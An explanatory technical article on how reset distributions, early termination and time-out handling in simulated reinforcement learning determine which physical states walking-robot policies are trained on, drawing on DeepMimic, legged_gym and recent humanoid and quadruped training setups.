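# How episode termination and reset distributions shape what walking robots learn

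## How simulated training episodes begin and end

Many walking robots are controlled by a neural network, called the policy, that turns sensor readings into joint commands many times a second. Engineers usually train the policy rather than write the walking motion by hand, and they usually start in a physics simulator because an untrained robot falls over constantly and motors are expensive. The training method is reinforcement learning, in which the simulated robot tries something, a formula scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

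Training is divided into episodes, each of which is one simulated run of the robot. An episode starts with a reset, which places the robot in some state, usually standing, and ends when the robot falls or time runs out. The reset and the ending conditions largely determine which physical situations the policy is trained on. A policy trained only on the states between standing and falling has not been trained for situations where the robot is lying on its back, hanging from a strap or stuck under a shelf.

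### The training loop

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the training loop that robotics groups were still using in 2026. Its main robot was ANYmal, a dog-sized quadruped. Fifty times per simulated second, the policy receives an observation: the body's velocity, the direction of gravity, the joint angles and speeds, the policy's own previous output, and 108 measurements of the surrounding terrain. It outputs a desired position for each joint. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller then pulls each joint toward its target, much as a damped spring would, while the simulator advances the physics in four steps of 5 milliseconds. Finally, a reward function adds points for matching the commanded walking speed and turning rate and subtracts points for bouncing, high torques, jerky joint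 commands and knocking the knees against things.

In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, Singh and Makhabel (2026) used the same kind of loop to train a much smaller robot, a 25-centimetre, 800-gram biped. The loop takes 61 numbers as input and outputs 14 joint targets.

Training with one simulated robot would take too long, so Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 copies at once on one graphics card. Each copy took 24 steps, a little under half a second of simulated time, to produce a combined batch of 98,304 samples for each network update. After 1,500 updates, which took under 20 minutes and covered about 34 days of simulated time across all the copies, the policy could climb stairs. Singh and Makhabel also used 4,096 copies and 24 steps per update. *Motion Retargeting with Spatiotemporal Preferences for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) used the same numbers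 for the Unitree G1, a humanoid.

The update usually comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO). Alongside the policy, PPO trains a second network, the critic, which predicts the total future reward from a given state, counting distant rewards for less. If an action led to more reward than the critic predicted, its advantage, A, is positive, and PPO makes the action more likely in similar states. If it led to less, PPO makes it less likely. To keep one lucky batch from wrecking a working gait, the algorithm limits how much credit it gives for a change. For each sampled action it maximizes

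min( r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A )

where r is the action's probability under the new network divided by its probability under the network that collected the data, and "clip" holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good action has become 1.2 times as likely as before, making it likelier still earns nothing. The same holds for a bad action that has dropped to 0.8 times its old probability. PPO passes over the batch a few times (five, in both Rudin's settings and Singh and Makhabel's), throws it away, and collects a new one with the updated policy.

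So the data always come from wherever the current policy happens to take the robot. PPO is not the only option. *STRIDE* (2026) trained a humanoid to walk with an off-policy algorithm, which stores old experience in a buffer and reuses it. That changes how long a stumble stays in the data, but a buffer cannot supply a kind of situation that no episode ever reached. (*STRIDE* does add left-right mirror images of its recorded steps, but a mirrored walk is still a walk.)

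### Resets, early terminations and time-outs

The reset distribution is the set of states from which episodes can begin, with the probability of each. It is often very narrow. In *Learning Bipedal Walking On Planned Footsteps For Humanoid Robots*, Singh, Benallegue and colleagues (2022) started two human-sized humanoids in a "half-sitting" posture, with knees slightly bent, in which the robot stays upright if undisturbed. They varied this posture only by adding a little random noise to the joint angles.

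Early termination means ending an episode because the robot has met a failure condition. In the same study, the episode ended when the robot's root (the pelvis) dropped below 60 centimetres or when the robot collided with itself. This was meant to keep unfavorable samples from dominating the data, an argument also made in *DeepMimic* (2018), a system for animating simulated characters. A robot can meet a failure condition while still on its feet. *X-WBC* (2026), a controller that makes humanoids follow reference motions, ends a training episode when the root's height is off by 25 centimetres or its orientation by 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees).

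A time-out ends an episode because it has reached its maximum length, 20 seconds in Rudin's setup, rather than because the robot has failed. The training code has to treat the two endings differently. The critic learns by comparing its prediction for a state with a target. On an ordinary step, the target is the reward just received plus the discounted predicted value of the next state. At a failure, the target is the reward alone, since no further rewards follow. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argued in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that when the time limit is only a training convenience, the target at a time-out should still include the predicted value of the next state, as if the run had continued. They trained a simulated one-legged hopper this way in episodes of only 200 steps, and it then hopped for at least a million steps. Rudin and colleagues found that the same correction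 raised total reward by roughly 10 to 20 percent.

A time-out therefore keeps future rewards in the calculation, while a termination removes them. A policy in training learns as if nothing follows a fall, but time continues for a real robot after it falls. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (2024) points out that an unmodified task would never terminate, because the real world does not. Designers add early termination because it helps, and it improved training considerably in all three tasks tested in the paper.

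### How often each state turns up in the data

Suppose an episode lasts T steps, and the policy acts in state s on N(s) of them. The training state distribution is then

d(s) = E[N(s)] / E[T]

or expected visits to the state before the episode ends, divided by expected episode length. Joint angles vary continuously, so in practice "s" stands for a class of states, such as "torso on the ground".

Huang (2020) proved in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that endlessly repeated episodes settle into this distribution for any fixed policy if episodes have a finite average length and their lengths vary a little. Two possible lengths with no common factor greater than 1 are enough. Huang also counts the terminating state once per episode, but in that state the next episode begins whichever action the policy picks.

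The formula divides one average by another, so long episodes count for more than short ones. If half the episodes last 50 steps and half last 1,000, the long ones supply about 95 percent of the data. The distribution also changes as the policy improves. Huang notes that average episode length can change by orders of magnitude during learning, and it grew sevenfold in one test on a simulated hopper.

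A robot visits a state only if an episode starts there or the robot moves there from another state before the episode ends.

### The state that ends the episode

The policy never acts in the state that triggers a termination, because the software resets the robot first. At each step, mjlab, the open-source framework that Singh and Makhabel used, applies the policy's action, advances the physics, checks the termination conditions, computes the reward, resets any robot whose episode has ended, and then computes the policy's next observation. If the torso has just hit the floor, that observation shows the robot back in its starting pose.

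Other tools handle this differently, but the effect on the policy is the same. *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) describes the reset modes of Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning. In one mode, the software stores the final observation separately and returns the new episode's first observation in its place. In another, the software doesn't reset until the next call, and Towers warns programmers to exclude the meaningless step in between from the training data. PyTorch's documentation describes a connector for Isaac Lab, another robot simulator, that can fill the slot for the final observation with "not a number" markers.

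When a fall ends the episode, the robot loses all future reward, so PPO makes the actions that led to the fall less likely. But training provides no information about which actions would be good once the robot is on the floor. The network still outputs joint targets there, because it produces an output for any input. Those targets are extrapolated from training on upright walking.

How well a policy handles unfamiliar starting poses depends on the robot's body. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained simulated figures from nearly identical starting poses, then tested them from poses drawn across the joints' whole range. Walker2D, a two-legged figure, scored about 2,459 from its usual start and under 10 from the unfamiliar ones. Part of that drop reflects the difficulty of many random poses, but a policy trained on the wide range of starts scored 585. With HalfCheetah,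 another two-legged figure, the narrowly trained policy scored 2,118 from the wide starts, slightly more than the policy trained on them. Reda and colleagues attribute this to the figure's natural stability on the ground, which quickly brings it into similar states from almost any start. Extrapolation therefore seems tolerable when physics returns the robot to a familiar state, which usually doesn't happen when a robot is on its back.

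### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. They come from arithmetic, not from an experiment.

At 50 time steps a second, a 20-second episode has 1,000 time steps. Suppose a robot early in training always falls after 50 time steps and cannot get up. Without early termination, it spends the other 950 on the ground, so 95 percent of its data shows it lying down. If the episode instead ends when the robot falls, none of the data does, and the same 1,000 time steps cover 20 attempts at the first second of walking.

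A skilled policy might fall midway through one episode in 20 and stay down because it has never practised getting up. Without early termination, it spends 500 of every 20,000 steps on the ground, or 2.5 percent. With early termination, the share is again zero. By this stage there is little risk of useless thrashing filling the dataset, but early termination still leaves the policy with no data on what to do after a fall.

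Suppose the designers now let 10 percent of episodes start with the robot fallen. They have to suspend the torso-contact rule in those episodes until the robot has stood up. Otherwise, each fallen episode ends after a single step, and the robot spends only about one step in 9,000 on the ground. With the rule suspended and every episode lasting the full 1,000 steps, the robot gets less practice at getting up as it improves. It spends 10 percent of all steps on the ground if it never gets up, 5 percent if it takes 10 seconds, and 1 percent if it takes 2 seconds.

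The same setting has a much larger effect for a beginner policy. Its episodes last 50 steps when they start standing and 1,000 when they start fallen, so the average episode has 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 145 steps, of which 100 are on the ground. The fallen starts make up a tenth of the episodes but supply 69 percent of the data, which restores most of the imbalance that early termination was meant to prevent. The share of fallen data therefore depends on episode lengths as well as on the fraction of fallen starts.

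### Why a state is missing

A simulated robot can enter a state only by starting an episode there or by moving into it during an episode. A state may therefore be missing from training for three reasons: termination ends episodes before the robot reaches it, the reset distribution never starts episodes there, or the simulator contains nothing that could cause it. These causes often occur together, but each needs a different fix, and fixing one may have no effect while another remains.

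The table applies them to a common walking setup in which the robot starts standing, the episode ends on torso contact, and the terrain has nothing above or around the robot.

| Situation | Does termination cut it off? | Do episodes start there? | Can the simulator produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted on the ground | Yes, when the torso touches down | No | Yes, gravity and a floor are enough |
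| Lifted and held in the air | Not under a torso-contact rule | No | Only with a rope, a hand or an equivalent force |
| Pinned under an object | Yes, if the object or the floor touches the torso | No | Only with an object and body parts that can collide with it |

Adding upside-down positions to training is the easy case because the simulator can already produce them. Designers can relax the termination rule, start some episodes with the robot upside down, or do both. If they just relax the rule, the policy encounters only the positions the robot happens to fall into, and a robot that mostly pitches forward may rarely end up on its back.

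A torso-contact rule would not end the episode of a robot lifted into mid-air, but *X-WBC*'s height rule would if the robot's root rose more than 25 centimetres above its reference. If designers reset the robot with its feet a metre off the ground, it would fall freely and land after 0.45 seconds, or about 23 steps, because nothing in the simulator holds it up. A hanging robot is instead pulled steadily at the point of suspension and has nothing under its feet for as long as someone holds it. To train on that, designers have to add the pull to the simulation.

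All three causes apply to the pinned robot, and the simulator's shortcomings can be easy to overlook. To save computing time, Rudin and colleagues kept collision shapes only for the robot's feet, shanks, knees and base. A beam laid across the robot's thigh in that simulation would pass straight through it. Their terrain included stairs and raised obstacles, which can trip a robot but cannot lie on top of it.

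An off-nominal state is a physical situation outside normal operation, such as lying inverted, hanging or being trapped. An out-of-distribution state is one that is absent, or nearly absent, from the training data. A robot on its back is in both kinds of state if it uses an ordinary walking policy, but only in an off-nominal state if its policy trains from fallen poses. Surroundings can also be new without giving the policy new inputs. Singh and Makhabel trained their small biped on open slopes without walls, and it then solved a simulated maze with corridors about 40 centimetres wide in seven runs out of seven. A separate program did the steering, and the walking policy received only velocity commands and readings from the robot's own body, which stayed close to ordinary walking. Those inputs could become new if the robot got wedged in a corner.

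### Why randomizing friction and mass does not help

Designers who train policies in simulation usually also use domain randomization, varying properties of the simulated robot and its world so that the policy tolerates differences from reality. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) describes the purpose as aligning training conditions with real-world dynamics. Singh and Makhabel randomized nine quantities: the centre of mass of the body and of the head, overall mass, the motors' rotor inertia, joint friction, foot friction, battery voltage, and errors in the joint and orientation sensors. None of these sets the robot's position or pose, so randomizing them does not by itself cover unusual situations. They change how the robot responds to a command from wherever it already is, or how accurately it senses its own position.

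Randomizing friction or mass changes the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, but not where episodes start or what ends them. A slippery floor makes falls more frequent, but the same condition still ends the episode. A robot at 95 percent of its normal weight still starts the episode standing on the floor. Reda and colleagues likewise note that changing the starting states does not alter the dynamics, whereas changing masses or limb lengths does.

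*Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025) trains a get-up policy by starting each episode with the robot lying down, its torso and joints turned by up to 90 degrees from their initial position. It separately varies mass by 10 percent and friction by 15 percent. The data on fallen robots come from the starting poses. If the robot started on its feet with the same mass and friction ranges, this would be a walking setup with small variations in mass and friction.

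Some forms of randomization widen the range of states a robot encounters. Rudin and colleagues shoved each robot every 10 seconds, changing its speed by up to a metre per second. *HuMBLE* (2026) reports that roughening the terrain exposed its policy to a much wider range of ankle angles and impacts. Such disturbances give the robot useful practice in states between steady walking and falling, where it can still recover. With early termination, however, harder shoves cause more near-falls and end more episodes, but still give the robot no practice on the floor.

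The term "domain randomization" is also used loosely. mjlab handles randomization and state resets through one shared list of "events", and *ODYSSEY* (2025), a system for four-legged robots with an arm, lists the starting position and joint angles in its domain randomization table alongside friction and mass. Finding out whether a policy was trained with the robot upside down therefore requires checking both the ranges for the starting pose and the conditions that end an episode.

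## DeepMimic (2018): ending episodes at a fall to select the training data

Designers ended training episodes at a fall well before 2018, but they tended to mention it in passing and seldom measured its effect. In *DeepMimic*, Xue Bin Peng, Pieter Abbeel, Sergey Levine and Michiel van de Panne argued for the practice explicitly and tested it. They worked on simulated characters for computer animation, but researchers who train robots later adopted both the method and the reasoning.

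Each policy learns to imitate one recorded motion, such as a walk, a cartwheel or a backflip, that lasts a few seconds at most. The main character is a 45-kilogram humanoid. Thirty times a second, the policy receives the state of the body and a phase, a number that runs from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end and so indicates which pose is due. It outputs target angles for the joints. The reward at each step measures how closely the character matches the clip:

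reward = 0.65 × joint angles + 0.10 × joint speeds + 0.15 × hand and foot positions + 0.10 × centre of mass

Each of the four terms equals 1 for a perfect match and shrinks toward 0 as the error grows. If a body part such as the torso or head touches the ground, the episode ends and the character gets zero reward for the remaining time.

### Two reasons to stop at a fall

Ending an episode at a fall shapes the reward. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so losing the remaining steps acts as a penalty. Peng and colleagues found that without this penalty, a character could settle into falling over and miming the motion on the ground. This is possible because three-quarters of the reward depends on joint angles and speeds, which a character can partly match in any position.

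Giving zero reward after a fall penalizes falling only if ordinary steps earn more than zero. If deductions make the reward for a typical step negative, a policy does better by falling quickly. Designers therefore often add a bonus for every step survived, and its size affects what the policy learns. Reda and colleagues found that a simulated two-legged walker fell forward when they removed the bonus, and balanced without ever taking a step when they set it to five times the default.

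Ending episodes at a fall also keeps unhelpful samples from crowding rarer, useful ones out of the training data. If episodes continue after a fall, most samples from early training show the character "struggling on the ground in vain", as in the worked example above, and the network uses much of its capacity to model those states. Peng and colleagues compare this to class imbalance in classifier training. For example, a classifier trained on thousands of healthy scans for every scan showing a tumour can achieve a low error rate while learning very little about tumours.

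A designer could keep only the penalty by continuing the simulation after a fall with zero reward, or only the data selection by ending the episode at the fall and crediting the critic's predicted value, as at a time-out. *DeepMimic* turns both effects on or off together in its experiment and explains the result mainly by the penalty. The data-selection explanation is plausible, and later researchers repeated it, but this experiment does not test it separately.

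### Starting in the middle of a backflip

The other technique that *DeepMimic* tests changes where episodes begin. The obvious choice, starting every episode at the first frame of the clip, makes a backflip hard to learn. The policy has to learn the takeoff before it can practise anything later, and a jump that ends in a bad landing earns less reward than not jumping at all. The policy also has no evidence that turning over in mid-air earns a high reward until it has done so, which requires a carefully coordinated jump. Discounting weakens the signal further. Each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 5 percent, so at the start of the 1.75-second backflip clip, a reward for the landing counts for only about 7 percent of its full value.

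Reference state initialization solves this by starting each episode at a random moment of the clip, with the character's pose and speeds copied from the recording. Some episodes start with the character upside down in the air, others just before touchdown, so the policy trains on landings from the start. The critic also learns that mid-flip states are valuable, so a takeoff that leads to them earns credit even before the policy can complete the whole motion. Sharon and van de Panne used a similar strategy for a two-dimensional walking figure in 2005.

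These starts give a backflip policy plenty of data on being upside down, but only in mid-air and rotating at roughly the right speed. The policy gets no data on lying on its back, because no frame of the clip shows that and the episode ends when the torso touches the ground. A policy whose reset distribution includes inverted poses has therefore not necessarily practised getting up.

In tests by Reda and colleagues, a wide range of starting poses made Walker2D more robust, but most of their simulated figures learned more slowly and ended with lower scores as the range widened. Reference state initialization avoids much of this slowdown and loss of score because every starting state lies on a motion that the policy is supposed to learn anyway.

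### What the ablation found

Peng and colleagues measured what each technique contributed by running an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method at a time. They then tested every policy the same way, starting from a fixed state with early termination switched off, so a character could still collect reward after falling. The scores below are total rewards, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible and 1 the highest.

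| Training method | Walk | Backflip | Sideflip | Spinkick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both techniques | 0.980 | 0.791 | 0.823 | 0.848 |
| Without reference state initialization | 0.981 | 0.730 | 0.717 | 0.858 |
| Without early termination | 0.974 | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.358 |

Removing early termination cut the score by more than half for all three acrobatic skills. Removing reference state initialization changed the scores much less, but the backflip policy trained this way scored 0.730 without learning to flip. It made a small backward hop and stayed upright, which matched the recording well enough to earn most of the reward.

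Most of the paper's figures come from a single training run per skill, because each run took days. DeepMimic reports consistent behavior across three runs with different random seeds for both the backflip and the run. A drop from 0.791 to 0.379 is unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of about 0.01, such as those in the walking column, mean little.

### Does walking need early termination?

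Based on these figures, walking hardly needs episodes to end at a fall. A character imitating a walking clip learned about as well when every episode ran for the full 20 seconds, regardless of how much of that time it spent on the floor. This is probably because a walking policy soon stops falling, so the imbalance in the data goes away. A backflip, by contrast, needs such a precise takeoff that many attempts still fail late in training.

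The result has limits, though. The walker trained without early termination still had reference state initialization, and it was rewarded at every step for matching the recorded pose. Rudin's ANYmal had no such recording, and the table has no row for a policy trained with neither early termination nor reference state initialization. The test also started the character in a good position, and a walker that scores 0.974 can hardly have fallen, so the test doesn't show whether the extra time on the ground taught the policy anything about getting up.

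Final scores also don't show how long learning took. In *Self-Imitation Learning of Locomotion Movements through Termination Curriculum*, Babadi, Naderi and Hämäläinen (2019) trained three simulated characters to walk at one metre per second, using at most about 20 million samples per run, compared with 61 million for the walking policy in *DeepMimic*. With this few samples, stopping episodes early made a clear difference for the two-legged characters, an orc and a walking machine. It mattered less for a four-legged wolf, which rarely falls even when its policy acts at random. For a walker with a motion to imitate, early termination therefore looks more like a way to shorten training than a requirement for learning.

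It is less clear whether that holds without a recorded motion. Singh and colleagues had none when they trained two human-sized humanoids to walk in 2022. They repeated the class-imbalance argument, citing *DeepMimic*, but did not test training without early termination. They said they ended episodes early to avoid states from which the robot could not regain its balance. A fall was probably such a state for their robots, because the policy controlled only the 12 leg joints, with the arms and upper body frozen, and one of the robots weighed over 100 kilograms.

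### Getting up as a separate skill

The humanoid in *DeepMimic* also learned to imitate two recordings of a person getting up, one from lying face down and one from lying face up. These clips begin with the torso on the floor, so the usual torso-contact rule cannot apply to them. The face-down policy took 49 million samples and the face-up policy 66 million, compared with 72 million for the backflip. A beginner training on a walking clip gained nothing by struggling on the ground, but the same body could learn to get up about as readily as it learned other skills, given suitable starting states and a suitable reward.

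Peng and colleagues then combined the two get-up policies with six others, including the backflip, cartwheel and roll. Each policy came with its own critic, and the system used the critics' predictions to choose between the policies. At the start of each motion cycle, it picked policy i with probability

p(i) = exp(V(i) / 0.3) / Σ exp(V(j) / 0.3)

where V(i) is the critic's prediction, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and the sum runs over all the policies. Suppose, for illustration, that the character is face down, the matching get-up policy predicts 0.8 and the other seven predict −0.5. The get-up policy then has a 92 percent chance of being the one selected. After a fall, the appropriate get-up policy took over without anyone having scripted the switch.

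The evidence for this switch is a video, not a success rate. A backflip critic is never trained on states where the character is on the floor, because its episodes end at the moment of contact. The switch works only if the critic predicts a low value for those states. It probably does, since the states just before a fall have low value and the network extrapolates from them, but training doesn't guarantee it.

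*ASE* (2022), a later system with the same lead author, used random initial states to train recovery into a single policy. None of its 187 motion clips shows anyone getting up. In 500 trials, the researchers shoved the character with 500 to 1,000 newtons for half a second, and it recovered from every fall, in 0.31 seconds on average and 4.1 seconds at most. They counted any contact other than the feet, even a hand touching the floor, as a fall, so the short average suggests that many of the falls were stumbles. The policy also sometimes got up with implausibly energetic spins and flips, which would be a bigger problem on a real robot than in an animation.

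### Moving the limit during training

The termination rule can change during training. Babadi and colleagues introduced a termination curriculum, which ends an episode whenever the reward for a single step drops below a threshold. Rewards ranged from 0 to 1, and they lowered the threshold steadily from 0.75 to 0.5. The policy therefore trains at first in many short episodes close to the reference motion, then practises correcting larger errors as it becomes more skilled.

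They compared the curriculum with three fixed thresholds (0.75, 0.5 and 0.25) and with no termination at all, training each version five times. The curriculum did best for both two-legged characters, for which the fixed threshold of 0.75 gave unstable results. For the wolf, the curriculum and the strict threshold performed about equally. Even at its loosest, the curriculum only widens the data from nearly perfect walking to include mediocre walking. A separate rule still ends the episode if anything but a foot touches the ground.

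Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, moved the limit in the opposite direction. They were training a Unitree G1 humanoid to copy athletes' movements, including jumps. They found that a policy that kept failing early in training learned to stay on the ground, which avoided the penalties for landing badly. They therefore began by ending an episode only when the robot strayed 1.5 metres from the reference motion, then gradually tightened the limit to 0.3 metres, so that the robot could learn basic balance before accuracy.

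The two schedules address different problems. Babadi's characters wasted time far from a gait they could easily find, whereas Gao's robot stopped attempting a motion before it had come close to performing it. The tightening schedule may also allow some training data from a robot lying on the floor. A G1 is about 1.3 metres tall, so unless another rule applies, a robot that falls on the spot could stay within a 1.5-metre limit for some time. It could not stay within the later 0.3-metre limit, and by then PPO has discarded the earlier batches.

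Tightening the limits has since become common. *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) uses the same curriculum, also starting at 1.5 metres, and *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026), a system that teaches humanoids martial arts from video, describes it as established practice. But *KungfuAthleteBot* relaxes the limits again in the last stage of training, when strong domain randomization pushes the robot further off course, to give it time to recover.

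*Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) explains such loosening most directly. Its limit on the position error of any tracked body part, apparently in metres, is 0.3 during initial training on motion capture, 0.5 when the robot learns to follow motions over terrain, and 1.2 during final fine-tuning. The researchers chose 1.2 because "with too strict a tolerance recovery behaviours will not be seen at all". A rule that keeps useless struggling out of the data can also keep out useful corrections.

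### Starting from states the simulator has already reached

Reference state initialization assumes that every moment of the recording is physically possible, which is often untrue when a person is handling an object. If the recording places a hand two centimetres from the box it is supposed to be holding, an episode that starts there begins with the box falling. Starting at an arbitrary moment is also difficult when data are missing, as in *DeVI* (2026), which trains simulated humanoids on synthetic videos and has no record of the object's full position and orientation.

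*InterMimic* (Xu, Ling and colleagues, 2025) explains how bad starting states can leave a gap in the data. If a recording contains a long flawed stretch, episodes that start inside it fail immediately. Episodes that start before it may be able to continue through the flaw, but each lasts at most 300 frames, or 10 seconds, so they end before reaching the far side. The policy then collects almost no useful data on that part of the motion. Some training systems make this worse by starting more often at moments with a high failure rate, on the assumption that those moments need practice.

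Their remedy, physical state initialization, keeps a buffer of possible starting states, which at first come from the recordings. When an episode earns more than a set amount of reward, the states it passed through can enter the buffer, and old or low-scoring ones drop out. Each new episode starts from a randomly chosen entry. In a state saved from a successful simulated run, the hand is actually touching the box, so the next episode can continue from there. To save computing time, the system considers updating the buffer after only one episode in 200.

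*InterMimic* also ends episodes for reasons other than falling. An episode stops if the object is on average more than half a metre from where it should be, if the distances between the body and the object are wrong by a similar amount, or if a required contact is missing for more than 10 frames in a row. *SimGenHOI* (2025) uses two of these checks and describes early termination as a standard technique.

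In an ablation by Xu and colleagues on recordings of one person handling a yoga mat, the full method sustained the imitation for 42.6 seconds, compared with 36.1 seconds without physical state initialization and 40.3 without the extra termination rules. The choice of starting states mattered more than the extra termination rules, the reverse of the scores for flips in *DeepMimic*. The comparison is loose because Xu and colleagues removed only the object-related rules and kept the ordinary ones, including one that ends the episode when the character's root drops below 15 centimetres.

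The buffer accepts states only from high-reward episodes, so it is unlikely to include a dropped box or a fallen character. A designer who wanted the policy to practise recovering from them could change the filter to accept states from failed episodes.

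## legged_gym and its successors: default resets and terminations for walking robots

Engineers who train a robot to walk at a commanded speed usually have no recorded motion for it to imitate, so they have to choose the starting poses and ending conditions themselves. Many begin with settings from published code. legged_gym, the library that Rudin and colleagues released with their 2021 paper on ANYmal, is an influential source of those settings. Rudin later co-wrote Isaac Lab and RSL-RL, the learning library that mjlab uses. Much of the 2021 setup reappears in newer code for other robots.

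### The 2021 recipe

Rudin and colleagues divided contacts into crashes and collisions. A crash is any contact on the robot's trunk, or base, and it ends the episode. A collision is a contact on a knee or shank, or between a foot and a vertical surface such as the face of a stair. Each collision only reduces the reward, by a thousandth of what the robot earns in the same time step for matching its commanded speed exactly. The training data can therefore include many strides in which a shin strikes a stair, but nothing that happens after the trunk touches something.

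An episode times out after 20 seconds unless the robot crashes first. Every 10 seconds, the simulator shoves the robot, only horizontally, at up to 1 metre per second along each axis.

Each episode starts at the centre of a square of terrain 8 metres wide, and the robot's previous performance determines which square. A robot that walks off the edge starts its next episode on harder ground, with higher steps or steeper slopes. A robot that covers less than half the distance it would have covered at its commanded speed starts on easier ground. Robots that finish the hardest level restart on a randomly chosen level, so the training data still includes easy terrain.

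Rudin and colleagues found it essential to start robots on easy terrain, but the curriculum also gives robots less practice in the places where they get stuck. If a robot spends most of an episode wedged against a step without its base touching anything, no failure condition ends the episode, but the robot starts the next one in front of a lower step.

The test of the finished policy used the same failure criterion as training. A run counted as a success only if the robot crossed the terrain without its base touching anything. The policy succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time on stairs with 20-centimetre steps, which shows how well it avoids crashes, but the test did not measure what the policy does after a crash.

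### Why a time-out needs a correction and a fall does not

When an episode reaches its time limit, the robot is reset to new terrain with new commands. The policy's observations don't show how much time is left, so the critic cannot predict a time-out, but it can often predict a fall because the robot's tilt and speed change first.

Some illustrative numbers show why this matters. Suppose a robot that walks perfectly earns 1 point per step, and each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1 percent. Walking on forever is then worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 points, and a well-trained critic predicts 100 throughout steady walking. In its simplest form, the advantage that PPO uses to judge an action is

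advantage = reward + 0.99 × predicted value of the next state − predicted value of this state

On an ordinary step this comes to 1 + 99 − 100 = 0, so the action was as good as expected. If the training code treats a time-out like a fall, it drops the middle term and gets 1 − 100 = −99. PPO then makes a good action less likely just because time ran out. Bootstrapping, which uses the critic's own prediction as part of its target, restores the middle term and returns the advantage to 0.

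After a real fall, −99 is the correct result, because the designer chose to give no reward after one. As the critic learns to recognize when a robot is about to topple, it predicts lower returns for the last few steps, and more of the blame goes to the earlier action that caused the fall.

Time-outs are rare but cause large errors. Once the robots have stopped falling, about 98 of the 98,304 steps in each of Rudin's batches are time-outs. PPO programs usually calculate advantages over several steps, so an uncorrected time-out would also lower the advantages of the actions before it. Rudin and colleagues point out that many programs avoid the problem by assuming that a time-out can only come on the last step of a batch. That assumption fails in their setup, where one episode spans more than 40 batches. Adding a clock to the observations would also make time-outs predictable, but a real robot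 has no 20-second limit.

According to the *Terminations* page of mjlab's documentation, the designer marks each ending condition as either a failure or a time-out, and the learning program should estimate future value only after a time-out. A designer could therefore mark even a tilt limit as a time-out, which is one way to keep *DeepMimic*'s data selection without its penalty. But the critic would then have to estimate the value of a toppling robot without any data on what happens next. If that estimate were too high, the policy could learn to make the robot fall.

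### Current settings

Isaac Lab and mjlab provide ready-made termination functions but leave most of the limits to whoever writes the task. In Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.terminations* (copyright through 2025), the functions for tilt, height and contact force have no default limits. The example in mjlab's documentation uses a tilt limit of 1 radian, or 57 degrees. Zakka, Liao and colleagues explain in *mjlab* (2026) that their framework copies Isaac Lab's design, in which users assemble a task from small, reusable functions. Readers therefore have to check each task's settings file for the actual limits.

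Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer of quadrupeds and humanoids, publishes such files in its training code, Unitree RL Lab. A Japanese-language guide, *環境設定パラメータ(velocity_env_cfg.py)*, reproduces one whose body-part names match a quadruped's. Another guide, *Parameter Tuning Guide*, lists the settings for the G1 humanoid. Both are third-party guides that don't identify the release they describe, so their values may differ from Unitree's current code. The table compares these values with the defaults in *legged_robot_config.py*, from the documentation of LeggedGym-Ex, a newer library in the style of legged_gym.

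| Setting | LeggedGym-Ex defaults | Unitree quadruped | Unitree G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact that ends the episode | None until the user names a body part | Base, above 1 newton | None |
| Tilt limit | About 84° | 0.8 radians (46°) | 0.8 radians (46°) |
| Minimum height | None | None | 0.2 m |
| Time-out | 20 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Starting position | One fixed point | Within 0.5 m along each horizontal axis | Random, range not listed |
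| Starting heading (yaw) | Fixed | Any direction | Random, range not listed |
| Starting roll and pitch | Zero | Zero | No randomization listed |
| Starting speed of the body | Zero | Zero | Not listed |
| Starting joint angles | Not listed | Default pose | Random, range not listed |
| Shoves | Up to 1 m/s every 15 s | Up to 0.5 m/s every 5 to 10 s | Up to 0.5 m/s every 5 s |

One newton is roughly the weight of a 100-gram object, so almost any touch on the quadruped's base ends the episode. Under the G1 settings, contact doesn't end the episode. Instead, a non-foot contact brings a penalty as large as the maximum reward in that step for matching the commanded speed, which is far heavier than the penalty in the 2021 recipe. A G1 can therefore drop to one knee or put a hand on the floor and continue, as long as its torso stays within 46 degrees of vertical.

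The G1's tilt and height limits detect different failures. Its reward favors a base height of 0.78 metres. If the robot toppled from that height like a rigid pole, it would reach the tilt limit with its base still about 0.54 metres up, well above the 0.2-metre height limit. The height limit therefore matters mainly when the legs fold and the robot sinks with its torso upright.

The quadruped starts upright partly because its settings file gives ranges for horizontal position and yaw but not for roll or pitch. The reset function described in Isaac Lab's *isaaclab.envs.mdp* treats any missing axis as zero.

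The names of settings can also be misleading. The joint reset event in the quadruped's file multiplies the default joint angles by a random number between 1.0 and 1.0, which leaves them unchanged. It also multiplies the default joint speeds by a random number between −1 and 1, which has no effect either if those defaults are zero. The G1 guide describes an event with the same name as randomizing the joint positions, but without the range we can't tell whether it does.

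Other libraries have similar rules. In MotrixLab's *Unitree GO1 Complex Terrain Locomotion*, a walking task for a small quadruped, every episode starts with the body at rest and ends if the trunk touches the ground. It also ends if the sum of the squared velocities exceeds 100 million, which corresponds to a speed of 10,000 metres per second. No robot can move that fast, so this rule is presumably meant to catch simulation errors.

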